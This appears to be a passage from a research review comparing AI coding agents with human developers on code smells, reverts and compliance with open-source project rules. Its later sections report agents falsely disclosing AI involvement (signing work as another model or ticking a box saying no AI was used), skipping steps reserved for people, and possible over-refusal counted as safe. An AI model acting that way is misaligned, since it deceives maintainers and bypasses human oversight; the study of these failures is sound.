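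In these projects, people were about equally likely to take part in reviewing pull requests from agents and from people, but AI reviewers covered a far larger share of the agents' pull requests. That difference alone would produce more automated comments on the agents' work. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of human comments on other people's pull requests.

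In the wider set of projects that Duma and colleagues examined, 61.4% of agents' pull requests received no review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed merged pull requests over time. In mid-2025, more than half of those by agents had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the level for human developers' pull requests, about 14%. A comparison based on flaws that reviewers noticed would therefore have made agents appear to get worse over those months even if their code had stayed the same.

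It is also unclear what counts as a review. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human work was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

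### The same code under two labels

Review records can't show whether reviewers judge AI code more harshly than it deserves, but researchers can test this by giving reviewers identical code and changing only the label that says who wrote it.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code. Each commit message said the author either had or had not used AI, and the page showed the author as a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the author, or on the number of comments. The junior label lowered ratings of the code's quality, readability and security but did not change the number of comments.

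Nearly all of these engineers themselves used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues contrast their result with that of an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. That penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the label, which was one sentence of plain text. The label described a person using AI as a tool, so the result may not apply to pull requests that an agent submits on its own.

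*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used a more conspicuous label. The study tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reading human-written Python, parts of which had a highlighted note saying a language model had generated them. Participants spent longer on the labelled parts, up to 60% longer for a complex 25-line passage. They did not scan the code any more finely, although many said they had been more thorough. The note also included the supposed prompt, and 14 participants used it in their review, so part of the extra time may have been spent comparing the code with the prompt.

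The experiments by Butler and colleagues and by Khojah and colleagues both used code with planted bugs, but neither team measured how many of the bugs reviewers found under each label. A comparison of violation rates needs that number. Reading the code for longer may or may not make reviewers more likely to find a bug.

### Hiding the author and planting flaws

A company that wants a fair count can begin by hiding authorship, removing names, co-author lines, branch names and commit messages before review. Reviewers may then find it hard to guess who wrote the code, since Horikawa and colleagues' classifier did little better than chance on commits of similar size. Asking reviewers to guess afterwards would show whether the blinding had worked. Authorship must also be hidden from automated reviewers, since labels can bias their results too.

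Blinding makes scrutiny more equal, but it doesn't reveal how much reviewers miss. To measure that, the company can plant known flaws in both groups' work, without telling the reviewers, and remove them before release. Suppose it plants 50 flaws in each group. Reviewers find 40 of those in the agents' work and 25 of those in the people's, so the detection probabilities are 80% and 50%. If the reviewers also find 120 real flaws in the agents' work and 90 in the same amount of human work, the estimated totals are

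agents: 120 ÷ 0.80 = 150  
people: 90 ÷ 0.50 = 180

The correction reverses the ranking, but fifty planted flaws are too few to be sure of the new order. The uncertainty in the detection probabilities alone gives overlapping ranges of about 135 to 179 for agents and 142 to 246 for people. The method also assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier, the company will overestimate the share of real flaws its reviewers find and underestimate the number they missed.

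### Checking a random sample by hand

To check for false alarms, experts must instead examine a random sample of flagged and unflagged changes and confirm or reject each suspected flaw. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 pull requests.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged sample with a real flaw | 50% | 70% |
| Unflagged sample with a real flaw | 5% | 10% |
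| Estimated pull requests with a flaw | 100 + 40 = 140 | 70 + 90 = 160 |

The tool flags agents' pull requests twice as often as people's, but people's work contains slightly more flawed pull requests. Checking only the flagged pull requests would have found 100 flawed ones from agents and 70 from people, which would have made agents look worse. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged pull requests, so extra checking is most useful there. If experts check 100 of the agents' 800 unflagged pull requests and find five with a flaw, the true number among all 800 could be anywhere from about 17 to 89.

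Experts also miss issues. Zhang and colleagues report that people reviewed the same 50 pull requests several times to list every real issue, and each pass found issues that the previous one had missed. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review that found that software inspections catch 57% of defects on average.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

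El-Emam and Laitenberger studied a way to estimate how many flaws remain undetected after a code review. Biologists developed the method to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. In code review, two people examine the same work separately, and a flaw that both find is like an animal caught twice.

Suppose reviewer A finds 40 real flaws, reviewer B finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. B found 20 of A's 40, or half. If B finds half of all flaws, then B's 30 are half of the total, which must be 60. In general,

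estimated total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) ÷ flaws found by both = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different flaws, so they missed about 10 of the estimated 60. Based on their simulations, El-Emam and Laitenberger favoured a version of this estimate by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which corrects a bias in small samples and gives a total of 59.5 here.

Someone must remove the false alarms before making the estimate. If 10 of the 20 flaws that only A reported were false alarms, the correct total would be (30 × 30) ÷ 20 = 45. The reviewers must also look for the same things. If A concentrates on security and B on logic, their lists will overlap very little and the estimate will be too high.

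Shared blind spots cause the opposite error and are harder to notice. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the reviewers find flaws independently. Suppose the work contains 100 flaws: 60 that a careful reader can spot and 40 too subtle for either reviewer to find. A finds two-thirds of the visible flaws and B finds half, which produces the same lists of 40 and 30 with an overlap of 20. The estimate is again 60, which covers only the visible flaws, so the reviewers have missed 50 flaws rather than the 10 it implies. Partial blind spots have a milder effect, because both reviewers tend to find the easy flaws, and the larger overlap lowers the estimate.

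*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) found this bias in real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four reviewers. Two AI reviewers would be a particularly risky pair because they may miss the same flaws. Zhang and colleagues had 20 automated tools review the same 50 pull requests, and all 20 missed the same six issues that experts had identified. A person and a security scanner should share fewer blind spots.

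For a comparison of agents and people, the most important question is whether reviewers miss a larger share of one group's flaws. If they overlook mistakes typical of AI, as Improta and colleagues suspect, the estimate will fall further short for agents' work than for people's. The company could test for this by planting some flaws of the kind agents tend to make, since it would know how many there were to find.

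## Agent and human pull requests in the same repositories

Projects differ in their programming languages, reviewers and automated checks. When agents and people work in the same project, these conditions affect both groups. Kraishan therefore compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people. All the human pull requests come from 810 repositories in which agents also worked.

All the agent pull requests in Kraishan's study come from a subset of *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The subset includes code changes, reviews and comments. It covers 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again.

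Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) found the agents' pull requests for *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* by searching GitHub for Devin's account name, the branch names that Codex, Copilot and Cursor use, and Claude Code's co-author line. They also sampled 6,618 human pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. Of these human pull requests, Kraishan kept those opened between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025 in repositories with agent work, and capped the number from any one repository.

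### Smells in the added code

Kraishan's script searches added lines of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for patterns such as hard-coded passwords, unsafe database queries and calls to functions like "eval", which run text as a program. Only 8,933 of the 37,623 pull requests had code that it could check. Kraishan tested the patterns on code with planted flaws and corrected one that had flagged ordinary import statements as unsafe file paths, inflating the count for that type of flaw about 150-fold.

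In Kraishan's study, 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's had a smell. The agents' odds of having one were 0.63 times the people's (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.85). Hard-coded credentials appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the people's, so they could account for up to 1.3 of the 1.7 percentage points between the groups. Calls to "eval" and similar functions were also rarer in the agents' pull requests, at 0.2% against 0.8%. No class of weakness was significantly more common in the agents' pull requests than in the people's.

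These rates depend heavily on the detector. Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, used a language model to judge 4,022 of AIDev's agent pull requests and found a smell in 38.9%, about 13 times Kraishan's figure. Most of those smells concerned the software supply chain (for example, the packages a project relies on), which Kraishan's eight classes do not cover. Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, scanned whole projects before and after 4,762 agent-written Python pull requests that had drawn no comments. The number of vulnerabilities stayed the same in 98.5% of cases, though a pull request that removed one vulnerability and added another would also count as no change. Neither study includes human pull requests for comparison, so neither can rank agents against people.

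Sakib and colleagues also found that human collaborators had introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaked credentials in these pull requests. Kraishan assigns each pull request to a single author, so a password that a developer adds to an agent's pull request counts against the agent.

### Reverts and the differences between agents

For each merged pull request, Kraishan collected the commits to its most-changed file over the next 90 days. He counted the pull request as reverted if any commit's message identified it as a revert, meaning that the commit undid an earlier change.

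| Author | Median lines changed | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63 | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 2,185 | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 76 | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 946 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 267 | 10.5% |
| People | 52 | 3,035 | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ significantly from people, and in opposite directions. A revert is weak evidence of a rule violation, since a team may undo a change because it no longer wants the feature. Kraishan also doesn't describe checking that the revert undid the pull request in question rather than another change to the same file. The count leaves out repairs whose messages don't mention a revert.

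The agents differ even more in their smell rates. The script flagged 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests, 2.5% of Codex's and 9.5% of Claude Code's. The combined agent rate therefore depends on each agent's share of the pull requests, and Codex supplied 59% of the agent pull requests that the script checked. Kraishan's totals imply a rate of about 3.5% for Devin and Copilot together. If all five agents had equal weight, the combined rate would be about 4.1%, close to the human 4.6%. An equal mix of Codex and Claude Code would have a rate of 6.0%, above the human rate.

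Credential smells also appeared in a higher share of Claude Code's pull requests (3.3%) than of people's (2.2%). GitGuardian's figures for leaked secrets show a difference in the same direction, but the 3.3% is only eight of the 241 Claude Code pull requests checked.

### Longer pull requests

Claude Code's high smell rate may come from the length of its pull requests. Their median length was 495 changed lines, more than nine times the human median of 52. If every line carried the same risk, and 4.6% of 52-line pull requests had a smell, about 36% of 495-line ones would have one, far more than Claude Code's actual 9.5%. This calculation is rough because pull requests vary widely in length, but length could easily explain the entire gap between Claude Code and people.

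Kraishan judged the per-line differences negligible using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen agent pull request has more smells per line than a randomly chosen human one, minus the chance that it has fewer. At least nine in ten pull requests in each group have no smells, so most of these comparisons are ties, and delta nearly equals the difference between the shares of pull requests with any smell. For Claude Code, that share is 9.5%, compared with 4.6% for humans. The difference is 4.9 percentage points, and delta is 0.05.

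Kraishan calls any delta below 0.147 negligible. An agent would exceed that threshold only if about 19% of its pull requests contained a smell, four times the human share. The result is therefore poor evidence that agents and people write equally safe code line for line.

Kraishan's comparison within size bands is more useful. It found no significant difference between agents and people in the four smaller bands, but in the largest, agents had fewer smells per line (delta = −0.08). A simple difference in length therefore can't explain the agents' overall advantage. Smells are so rare, though, that the comparison could have missed a real difference in the smaller bands.

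Studies disagree on whether agents or people write longer pull requests. Kraishan found a higher median for every agent than for people, but Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, found that people's were larger among merged pull requests in the same dataset. They added up the lines changed in every commit, so a line that its author rewrites counts more than once. This may explain the disagreement, because people's pull requests also had more commits.

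### Most of the agents' work came from other repositories

The 810 shared repositories contain only 9,750 of the agents' 33,596 pull requests. Kraishan kept the other 71% in the main results to make the estimates for each agent more precise. The revert table, for example, includes 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone, more than all the agents combined have in the shared repositories.

The smell rates also use the full set. If the script flagged 227 of all 7,708 agent pull requests it checked and 56 of the 1,225 human ones, those counts reproduce the published percentages, odds ratio, confidence interval and significance test. With only the shared repositories, the script would have checked about 2,200 agent pull requests, and the same odds ratio would have had a wider confidence interval, from about 0.44 to 0.91.

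The human code in Kraishan's sample comes from projects with at least 500 stars, while much of the agents' code comes from projects with no human pull requests in the sample, including less popular ones. This difference could greatly affect the comparison. When Barrak and colleagues compared infrastructure-code pull requests within the same repositories, agents' merge rate went from higher than humans' to lower. Nobody has published a within-repository comparison of Kraishan's smell rates, although the released data would allow it.

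The agents' pull requests are also heavily concentrated in some repositories. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, drew 3,760 pull requests from the same AIDev subset, and one repository supplied 24.8% of those they scored. Only Codex has enough pull requests in their sample to account for that share by itself. Kraishan limited how many human pull requests could come from one repository but describes no such limit for agents, and calculated confidence intervals as if every pull request were independent.

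Dautovi and Wu found that treating their own data this way made intervals 1.8 to 7.3 times too narrow. They measured a different outcome, but their range gives some idea of the risk. Widening the agents' part of the uncertainty in Kraishan's odds ratio by a factor of 1.8 raises the upper limit from 0.85 to 0.90. Widening it by a factor of 7.3 raises the limit to about 1.7, well above 1, the value that means no difference.

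Claude Code's smell rate is also hard to compare with the human rate because it covers a larger share of unmerged pull requests. The script could search only pull requests whose changed files Kraishan had retrieved from GitHub. Nearly all the human pull requests in that group had been merged, but about four in ten of Claude Code's had not. Any smells that reviewers caught and rejected are therefore missing from the human rate but may be present in Claude Code's.

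### How matching works

A stricter design pairs individual pull requests. Dautovi and Wu used one to study whether authors provide evidence that they tested their changes. Their procedure was as follows:

1. For each agent pull request, list the human ones from the same repository opened within 90 days of it.
2. Remove bots, pull requests that appear in AIDev, and people who have used an agent in that repository.
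3. Choose a human pull request in the same size band if there is one, and the closest in time if there are several. If no candidate is in that band, choose the closest in size.
4. Use each human pull request only once, and drop any agent pull request that has no candidate left.

The researchers then compare the results within each pair. Requiring the same repository is a form of exact matching, in which both members of a pair must have the same value on a feature. Exact matching becomes impractical with many features because few combinations contain both kinds of work. Five task types, four sizes and three languages make 60 combinations in every repository, most of which would contain only agents' work, only people's work, or nothing.

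Propensity scores can avoid this problem. A statistical model uses the recorded features to estimate the probability that an agent wrote each pull request. The estimate might be 80% for a small documentation change and 10% for a change to the login code. The researcher then pairs agent and human pull requests with similar probabilities, even if their individual features differ. The score can reflect only the features in the model, so this matching does not control for risks that nobody recorded.

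Either method works only if agents and people have both done some of each kind of work. If only people change the login code, there is no data on how agents would have handled it. This overlap is often missing. In Dautovi and Wu's sample, 2,194 of the 3,760 agent pull requests had no eligible human counterpart. They ended up with 1,454 complete pairs, 39% of the sample, all from projects where agents and people who don't use agents were both active.

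The last check is for balance, which means that the matched groups resemble each other on the recorded features. A common measure is

standardised difference = (agents' average − people's average) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation is a typical value for the two groups. Many researchers accept differences of up to about 0.1. In Dautovi and Wu's pairs, 29.7% of the agents' pull requests linked to an issue (a recorded bug or request) and 11.6% of the people's did, which is a standardised difference of 0.46. The difference for including tests was 0.20. When they adjusted for issue links, tests and size, the gaps in their main outcome shrank by 34% to 60%. Their scoring tool agreed poorly with human judges, so the outcome itself is unreliable, but the imbalance in issue links and tests does not depend on that tool.

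Agent and human pull requests are best matched on features fixed before work begins, such as what the task requires and which parts of the system it affects. If agents write longer code than people for the same task, and longer code has more flaws, then matching on length hides part of the difference in violations.

Barrak and colleagues applied a similar procedure to infrastructure code, the files that set up servers and networks. In 2,645 matched pairs, 10.4% of the agents' pull requests introduced a sustainability smell, compared with 10.3% of the human ones. In 179 pairs only the agent's pull request introduced one, and in 176 only the human's did. The paired odds ratio uses only these pairs, so it is 179 ÷ 176 = 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.25. These smells concern waste and maintainability, so the result can't replace Kraishan's on security. But the comparison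 is better than Kraishan's because each agent pull request was matched with a human one from the same repository and period.

### What the same repository leaves out

Matching on repository and period removes much of the effect of a project's popularity, conventions and automated checks. It also avoids comparing agents' work from one year with people's work from another. It does not account for who chose the task, how clearly they described it, or how much damage a mistake could do.

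Those choices depend partly on the product. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), maintainers give Copilot a GitHub issue, and it writes a pull request from that. Devin can explore a project and select tasks itself, while developers call on Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly. Kraishan suggests agents may have done well partly because people gave them clear, limited tasks, and says the study can't separate the effect of task choice from the quality of the agents' code.

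Dautovi and Wu kept much undisclosed AI work out of their human group by excluding anyone who had used an agent in the same repository. But the remaining developers may differ from those who used agents in experience or in the parts of the project they look after.

### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

Researchers can't adjust for a task feature that nobody recorded, but they can calculate how strong its influence would have to be to explain the whole gap between agents and humans. For example, humans might do more of the riskier tasks. The E-value measures how strongly, at minimum, task risk would have to be associated with both who wrote the code and code smells to explain that gap.

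Using the counts of 56 in 1,225 and 227 in 7,708, the people's smell rate is 1.55 times the agents'. The formula gives

E-value = ratio + √(ratio × (ratio − 1)) = 1.55 + √(1.55 × 0.55) ≈ 2.5

To explain away the whole difference, risky tasks would have to be at least 2.5 times as common in people's work as in agents', and at least 2.5 times as likely as other tasks to produce a smell. If one of these ratios were lower, the other would have to be higher. Smaller ratios could explain away the statistical significance alone. The confidence limit closest to no difference is an odds ratio of 0.85, or 1.18 when inverted. Smells are rare enough to treat this as a ratio of rates, which gives an E-value of about 1.6 in place of 2.5.

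Meeting the minimum is not enough if the risky tasks are rare. In general,

ratio produced = (1 + people's share × (risk − 1)) ÷ (1 + agents' share × (risk − 1))

where "share" is the proportion of tasks that are risky and "risk" is how many times likelier they are to produce a smell. If such tasks made up all of people's work and 40% of agents', a risk of 2.5 would produce a ratio of 1.56, enough to explain the gap. If they made up 10% and 4%, the same risk would produce a ratio of only 1.08.

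### What agents are asked to do

AIDev offers some evidence on whether the work differs this much. Li and colleagues used a language model to sort pull requests by purpose, based on their titles and descriptions. The figures below combine some of their categories and leave out the smaller ones. They cover an early version of the dataset, limited to repositories with at least 500 stars.

| Author | Features and fixes | Documentation and tests | Chores and build work |
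|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.3% | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Codex | 55.6% | 30.5% | 4.2% |
| Devin | 63.2% | 15.0% | 8.1% |
| Copilot | 71.9% | 14.2% | 5.3% |
| Cursor | 76.4% | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Code | 68.3% | 16.9% | 4.0% |

People do several times as much routine upkeep as agents, such as updating dependencies and build settings, but there is no obvious reason for this work to produce more of the smells that Kraishan counted. New features and bug fixes seem likelier sources, and agents do about as much of this work as people or more, so these broad categories don't explain the agents' lower smell rate. However, the table doesn't distinguish between kinds of new feature, such as a colour picker and a payment system.

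Security work is closer to the kind of risk in question. Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 security-related pull requests among the 33,596 by agents in AIDev (3.8%), and 634 among 4,306 by humans (14.7%). The human share is 3.8 times as high, but that ratio probably overstates the difference, since the human pull requests come from 198 repositories that the team selected because agents had done security work there.

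Even with these shares, security tasks would explain the whole gap only if they were about 7.3 times as likely as other tasks to produce a smell. A ratio of 2.7 would be enough to make the gap statistically insignificant. The true ratio is unknown, and security tasks could be more or less likely than others to produce a smell. Code that handles passwords gives an author more chances to write one into the code, but someone fixing a security problem may be more careful.

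Claude Code had the largest share of security-related pull requests, at 14.6%. If security work produces more smells, this is another reason, besides length, why Claude Code's rate was so high.

Some task features have effects much larger than 2.5-fold. In the infrastructure pairs from Barrak and colleagues, people were about 15 times as likely to introduce a sustainability smell when they created new infrastructure as when they modified existing settings. If a hidden feature affected security smells that strongly, it could explain Kraishan's gap even if it were only 1.6 times as common in people's work as in agents' work. Openly identified agents and people differed by about that much in how often they created new infrastructure, although the agents did this riskier work more often than people did.

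Task mix could therefore plausibly explain all of Kraishan's gap, or it could be hiding a larger advantage for agents. We can't tell which from the data, because they don't record how risky each task was before someone assigned it.

The mix of tasks that agents do has probably changed since the data ended in July 2025. *Agents on the Patch Path* found 448 reviewed security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) that referred to a commit explicitly crediting a coding agent, and most of them date from 2026. As agents take on more security work, their smell rate could rise or fall even if they handle each kind of task as well as before.

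## Agents' compliance with the rules of software projects

Besides code standards, software projects have rules about which tests to run, how to write commit messages, when to disclose AI help and which steps to leave to a person. Public repositories rarely show whether a contributor followed these rules, so researchers have turned to benchmarks, which record what agents do on set tasks and check it against the project's rules. Results for different agents are comparable because every agent gets the same tasks and checks. However, these benchmarks include no human contributors, and neither do many benchmarks that test the security of AI-written code.

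### Working patches and broken rules

The broadest of these benchmarks, SWE-CC, covers 12 open-source projects. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, had an AI model split the projects' contributor documentation into 1,759 separate rules. They kept the 823 mandatory rules that a program could check. The model then wrote a short program for each rule to check whether it applied and whether the agent had followed it. For example, SymPy, a mathematics library, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, so the program measures that line in each commit the agent made. If the agent made no commit, the rule does not apply.

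Two engineers independently reviewed 150 of the programs, and their verdicts imply that about 87% of all 823 programs check their rule correctly. Many programs rely on shortcuts. For example, Django, a web framework, has a rule that commit messages should be in the past tense, and the program for that rule looks for verbs that end in "-ed" or appear on a list of irregular forms. Using only the 294 programs that need no shortcut changed the compliance rates by less than five percentage points.

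The team tested four models, each in two scaffolds (the software that lets a model read files and run commands), on 500 bug-fixing tasks. The agents had to fix the bug and prepare commits and a pull request. Their instructions linked to the rules and told them to consult them first. Depending on the model and scaffold, the agents produced working patches in 74.6% to 94.4% of runs, but followed only 51.8% to 63.8% of the rules that applied. Runs with a working patch broke 7.7 rules on average.

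In a second version of the test, the team put all of a project's rules in one local file. These are the compliance rates for the scaffold OpenHands, averaged over the four models:

| Rules about | Links to the rules | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Commits | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull requests and releases | 39.6% | 58.9% |
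| AI-assisted contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Across both scaffolds, agents tried to open the linked documentation in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any rules from it in 12.6%. The rates in the first column therefore mostly reflect the agents' default behavior. Agents tend to write conventional Python whether or not they have read the style guide, but they can't guess that Django requires an issue number in the commit message and that Flask, another web framework, forbids one. They opened the local file in 91.6% of runs, and most violations of the commit rules disappeared, but compliance with the rules on AI-assisted contributions stayed low.

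An agent can also score a higher compliance rate by doing less, because fewer rules then apply. Dang and colleagues compare a one-line commit with no pull request text, which meets all six rules that apply to it (100%), with a full submission that meets 23 of 24 (96%). Human developers who write shorter descriptions than agents would score higher for the same reason.

### Violations that the final patch does not show

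Two agents can submit identical patches even if only one of them ran the tests that the project requires. Among runs with working patches, Dang and colleagues found that 50.3% of the violations could be detected only from the record of the run, not from the final patch. The team also counts rules about disclosing how the work was produced as needing this record, and agents broke the rules on AI use more often than any other kind. Even with the full record, the checking programs could determine compliance with only 64% of the testing rules that applied, because many of the others depend on test results that the record doesn't contain.

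Studies of ordinary repositories can examine only the results of an agent's work. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked agent commits from 268 projects against the projects' instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, which coding agents load at the start of a session. They excluded instructions such as "run the linter" (a tool that checks code style), because the changed files don't show whether the agent ran it. Of the 2,053 instructions they could test, agents always followed 54.4% and never followed 37.3%. The average compliance rate was 59.8%.

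About a quarter of these instructions applied to only one commit, which forces a result of 0% or 100%. But the split was nearly as sharp among instructions that applied to at least five commits, so the small number of commits doesn't explain it. Faulty checks are a bigger worry, because an agent could follow an instruction perfectly and still score 0%. Voria and colleagues inspected a sample of their checking programs by hand and found that 29% did not test the instruction correctly, often because the program treated an example in the file as a literal requirement.

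### Bans, disclosure and steps reserved for people

Another benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, focuses on rules about AI contributions. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four agents 106 issues from 49 projects with such rules. Depending on the rule, an agent complied if it declined to contribute to a project that bans AI work, truthfully disclosed its involvement, ran the required checks, or left steps reserved for people to a person. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring agent to the highest.

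| Rule | No reminder | Rule quoted in the instruction file | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not submit AI work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose AI use | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

The last column includes runs that complied from the start and runs that complied after one message naming the broken rule. The zeros come from small samples. Each agent had about 30 runs for bans, where a zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%, and only nine or ten for reserved steps.

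In 242 of the 248 violations that occurred without a reminder, the agent had not opened the file containing the rule. Some disclosures were also false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude's, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved. A scanner that checked only whether a disclosure was present would have passed the false signatures.

In the test of bans, a user had asked the agent to fix the issue, and Yang and colleagues counted preparing a pull request as submitting it, although the user could still decide not to send it. The test therefore measures whether an agent will refuse its user on a third party's behalf. The closest human equivalent is a contractor whose client asks for work that the project has banned, and nobody has measured how often contractors refuse. Projects often assign responsibility to the human instead of the agent.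 Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 policies on AI contributions and found that 43.4% hold the human contributor accountable.

### The wording of a rule

Compliance also depends on how a project phrases a rule. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files of 86 tasks, requiring agents to mark every Python function they added or changed with a certain comment. They wrote the rule as a direct order, an order with a reason, a condition ("if you add or modify...") and a prohibition ("never add or modify... without"). Claude Sonnet 5 complied in 71.6% of sessions with the direct order and 17.3% with the prohibition. Claude Opus 5's compliance varied less, from 78.0% with the direct order to 64.2% with the condition. Two open-weight models stayed below 21% with every wording.

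Tsuchida and colleagues tested one artificial rule and one sentence per style, so the differences may come from those particular sentences rather than from the styles. Still, rewording the rule changed one model's compliance by 54 percentage points, so a human rate measured with one wording could not be compared with an agent's rate measured with another.

### Facts that nobody gave the agent

An agent can know a rule but not know the fact that makes it apply, as in Wu and Gong's example of the onboarding folder. In another of their examples, a user asks an assistant to read a partner overview and an internal financial report, then email a combined summary to an outside partner. The assistant is allowed to read both documents, but sending the summary is a violation, and nothing on its screen marks the report as internal.

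When the prompt included the company's general rules but still hid which items were restricted, violations in risky cases fell from 95.3% to 40.7%, ranging from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The models still couldn't look up the missing facts, so much of the improvement probably came from greater caution. That caution may have led them to refuse legitimate requests, but the results don't show this because such refusals would also count as safe.

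A human newcomer given the same file names and the same request would have little chance of spotting the restricted document. The prompt also told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which discouraged them from asking first, the most obvious safeguard. An experienced employee might have the advantage of knowing that the personnel department leaves drafts in that folder, but nobody had told the models this.

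The closest evidence on human compliance comes from outside programming. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) asked AI agents and 176 people without legal training to choose images for websites, merchandise and slide decks from a set in which half were under copyright. When the instructions didn't mention copyright, people chose a copyrighted image in 36.3% of tasks, and two leading models did so in 38.3% and 40.4%. When the instructions said to respect copyright, people almost never chose one, but models still did in roughly 10% to 18% of tasks.

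This suggests that uninformed people do about as badly as agents and that people make better use of a rule once they are told it. The result may not apply to Wu and Gong's cases. A careful agent could find the copyright notice in each image's file data, but even a careful agent could not have discovered the restriction in Wu and Gong's tests.

### Rules that bind only AI users

Rules that only AI users can break are common, and they have no human baseline. Hora and colleagues found that 14.9% of AI policies forbid AI-written code and 48.8% require disclosure of AI use. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) quotes a project whose pull requests "must be opened by a real person", a rule that an agent breaks by opening one. SWE-CC includes 18 checks on rules that assume a person is involved, such as a requirement to certify that a human has read and understood the change, which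 an agent working alone can't truthfully do.

Rules on AI-assisted contributions make up only 4% of the rules in SWE-CC, but they apply in almost every run. They accounted for about 39% of all violations when agents had only links to the documentation, a figure calculated by multiplying the published counts by the violation rates. Without these rules, the overall violation rate would fall from 43% to about 33%. The 43% is therefore not directly comparable with a rate for people working without AI, because it includes thousands of violations that those people could not commit.

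Agents' compliance with disclosure rules should be compared with that of people who use AI tools, since the rules apply to them too. Barrak and colleagues found traces of agents in pull requests that appeared to be human, which shows that such people sometimes leave AI use unlabelled. The traces don't show how often a project required them to disclose it.

The rules also differ between projects. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 7.4% of projects that give agents rules for commit messages prohibit crediting AI there, and 3.5% require it, so a co-author line that follows one project's rules can violate another's. Studies that identify AI work by its co-author lines also miss agents that obey the prohibition.

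### How people treat project rules

None of these benchmarks or repository studies scores human contributors on the same project rules, and no other published study appears to do so. Older evidence suggests that people would also fall well short of full compliance. *Do as I Do, Not as I Say* (Elazhary, Storey and colleagues, 2019) followed 53 GitHub projects for four weeks. About 68% of the projects told contributors to submit pull requests, but 52 of the 53 had commits that went straight into the main version of the code without a linked pull request. On average, such commits made up 93% of a project's total. The true share may be lower, because the researchers relied on developers to mention the pull request a commit belonged to.

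Many of those commits probably came from maintainers who had permission to skip the pull request. A checker built from the written guidelines would record each of these commits as a violation, although nobody on the project would consider it one. Projects also have unwritten requirements. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) describes a tool that searches past reviews for expectations that supplement a project's documents. Regular contributors learn these expectations from reviewers' comments, but their scores on a benchmark based on documents would not reflect this.

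Using or ignoring a commit message format is a matter of compliance only if the project requires that format. In the Conventional Commits format, a message starts with the type of change, such as "fix:". *Agentic Much?* (2026) found this format in 513 of 790 sampled Claude Code commits (65%), while *ComBeautify* (2026) found it in 25% of 20.76 million commits from 6,500 projects. These figures don't show that agents follow rules more often than people do, because the samples come from different projects and periods, and many of the 6,500 projects may never have required the format.

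### What a fair human baseline would need

A fair comparison would have to hold AI agents and human developers to the same rules. Researchers would need to leave out rules that apply only to AI users, or test those rules on people who use AI, and ask maintainers beforehand which exceptions they accept. They should also measure violations against a fixed set of rules for each task, so that neither group can lower its rate by doing less.

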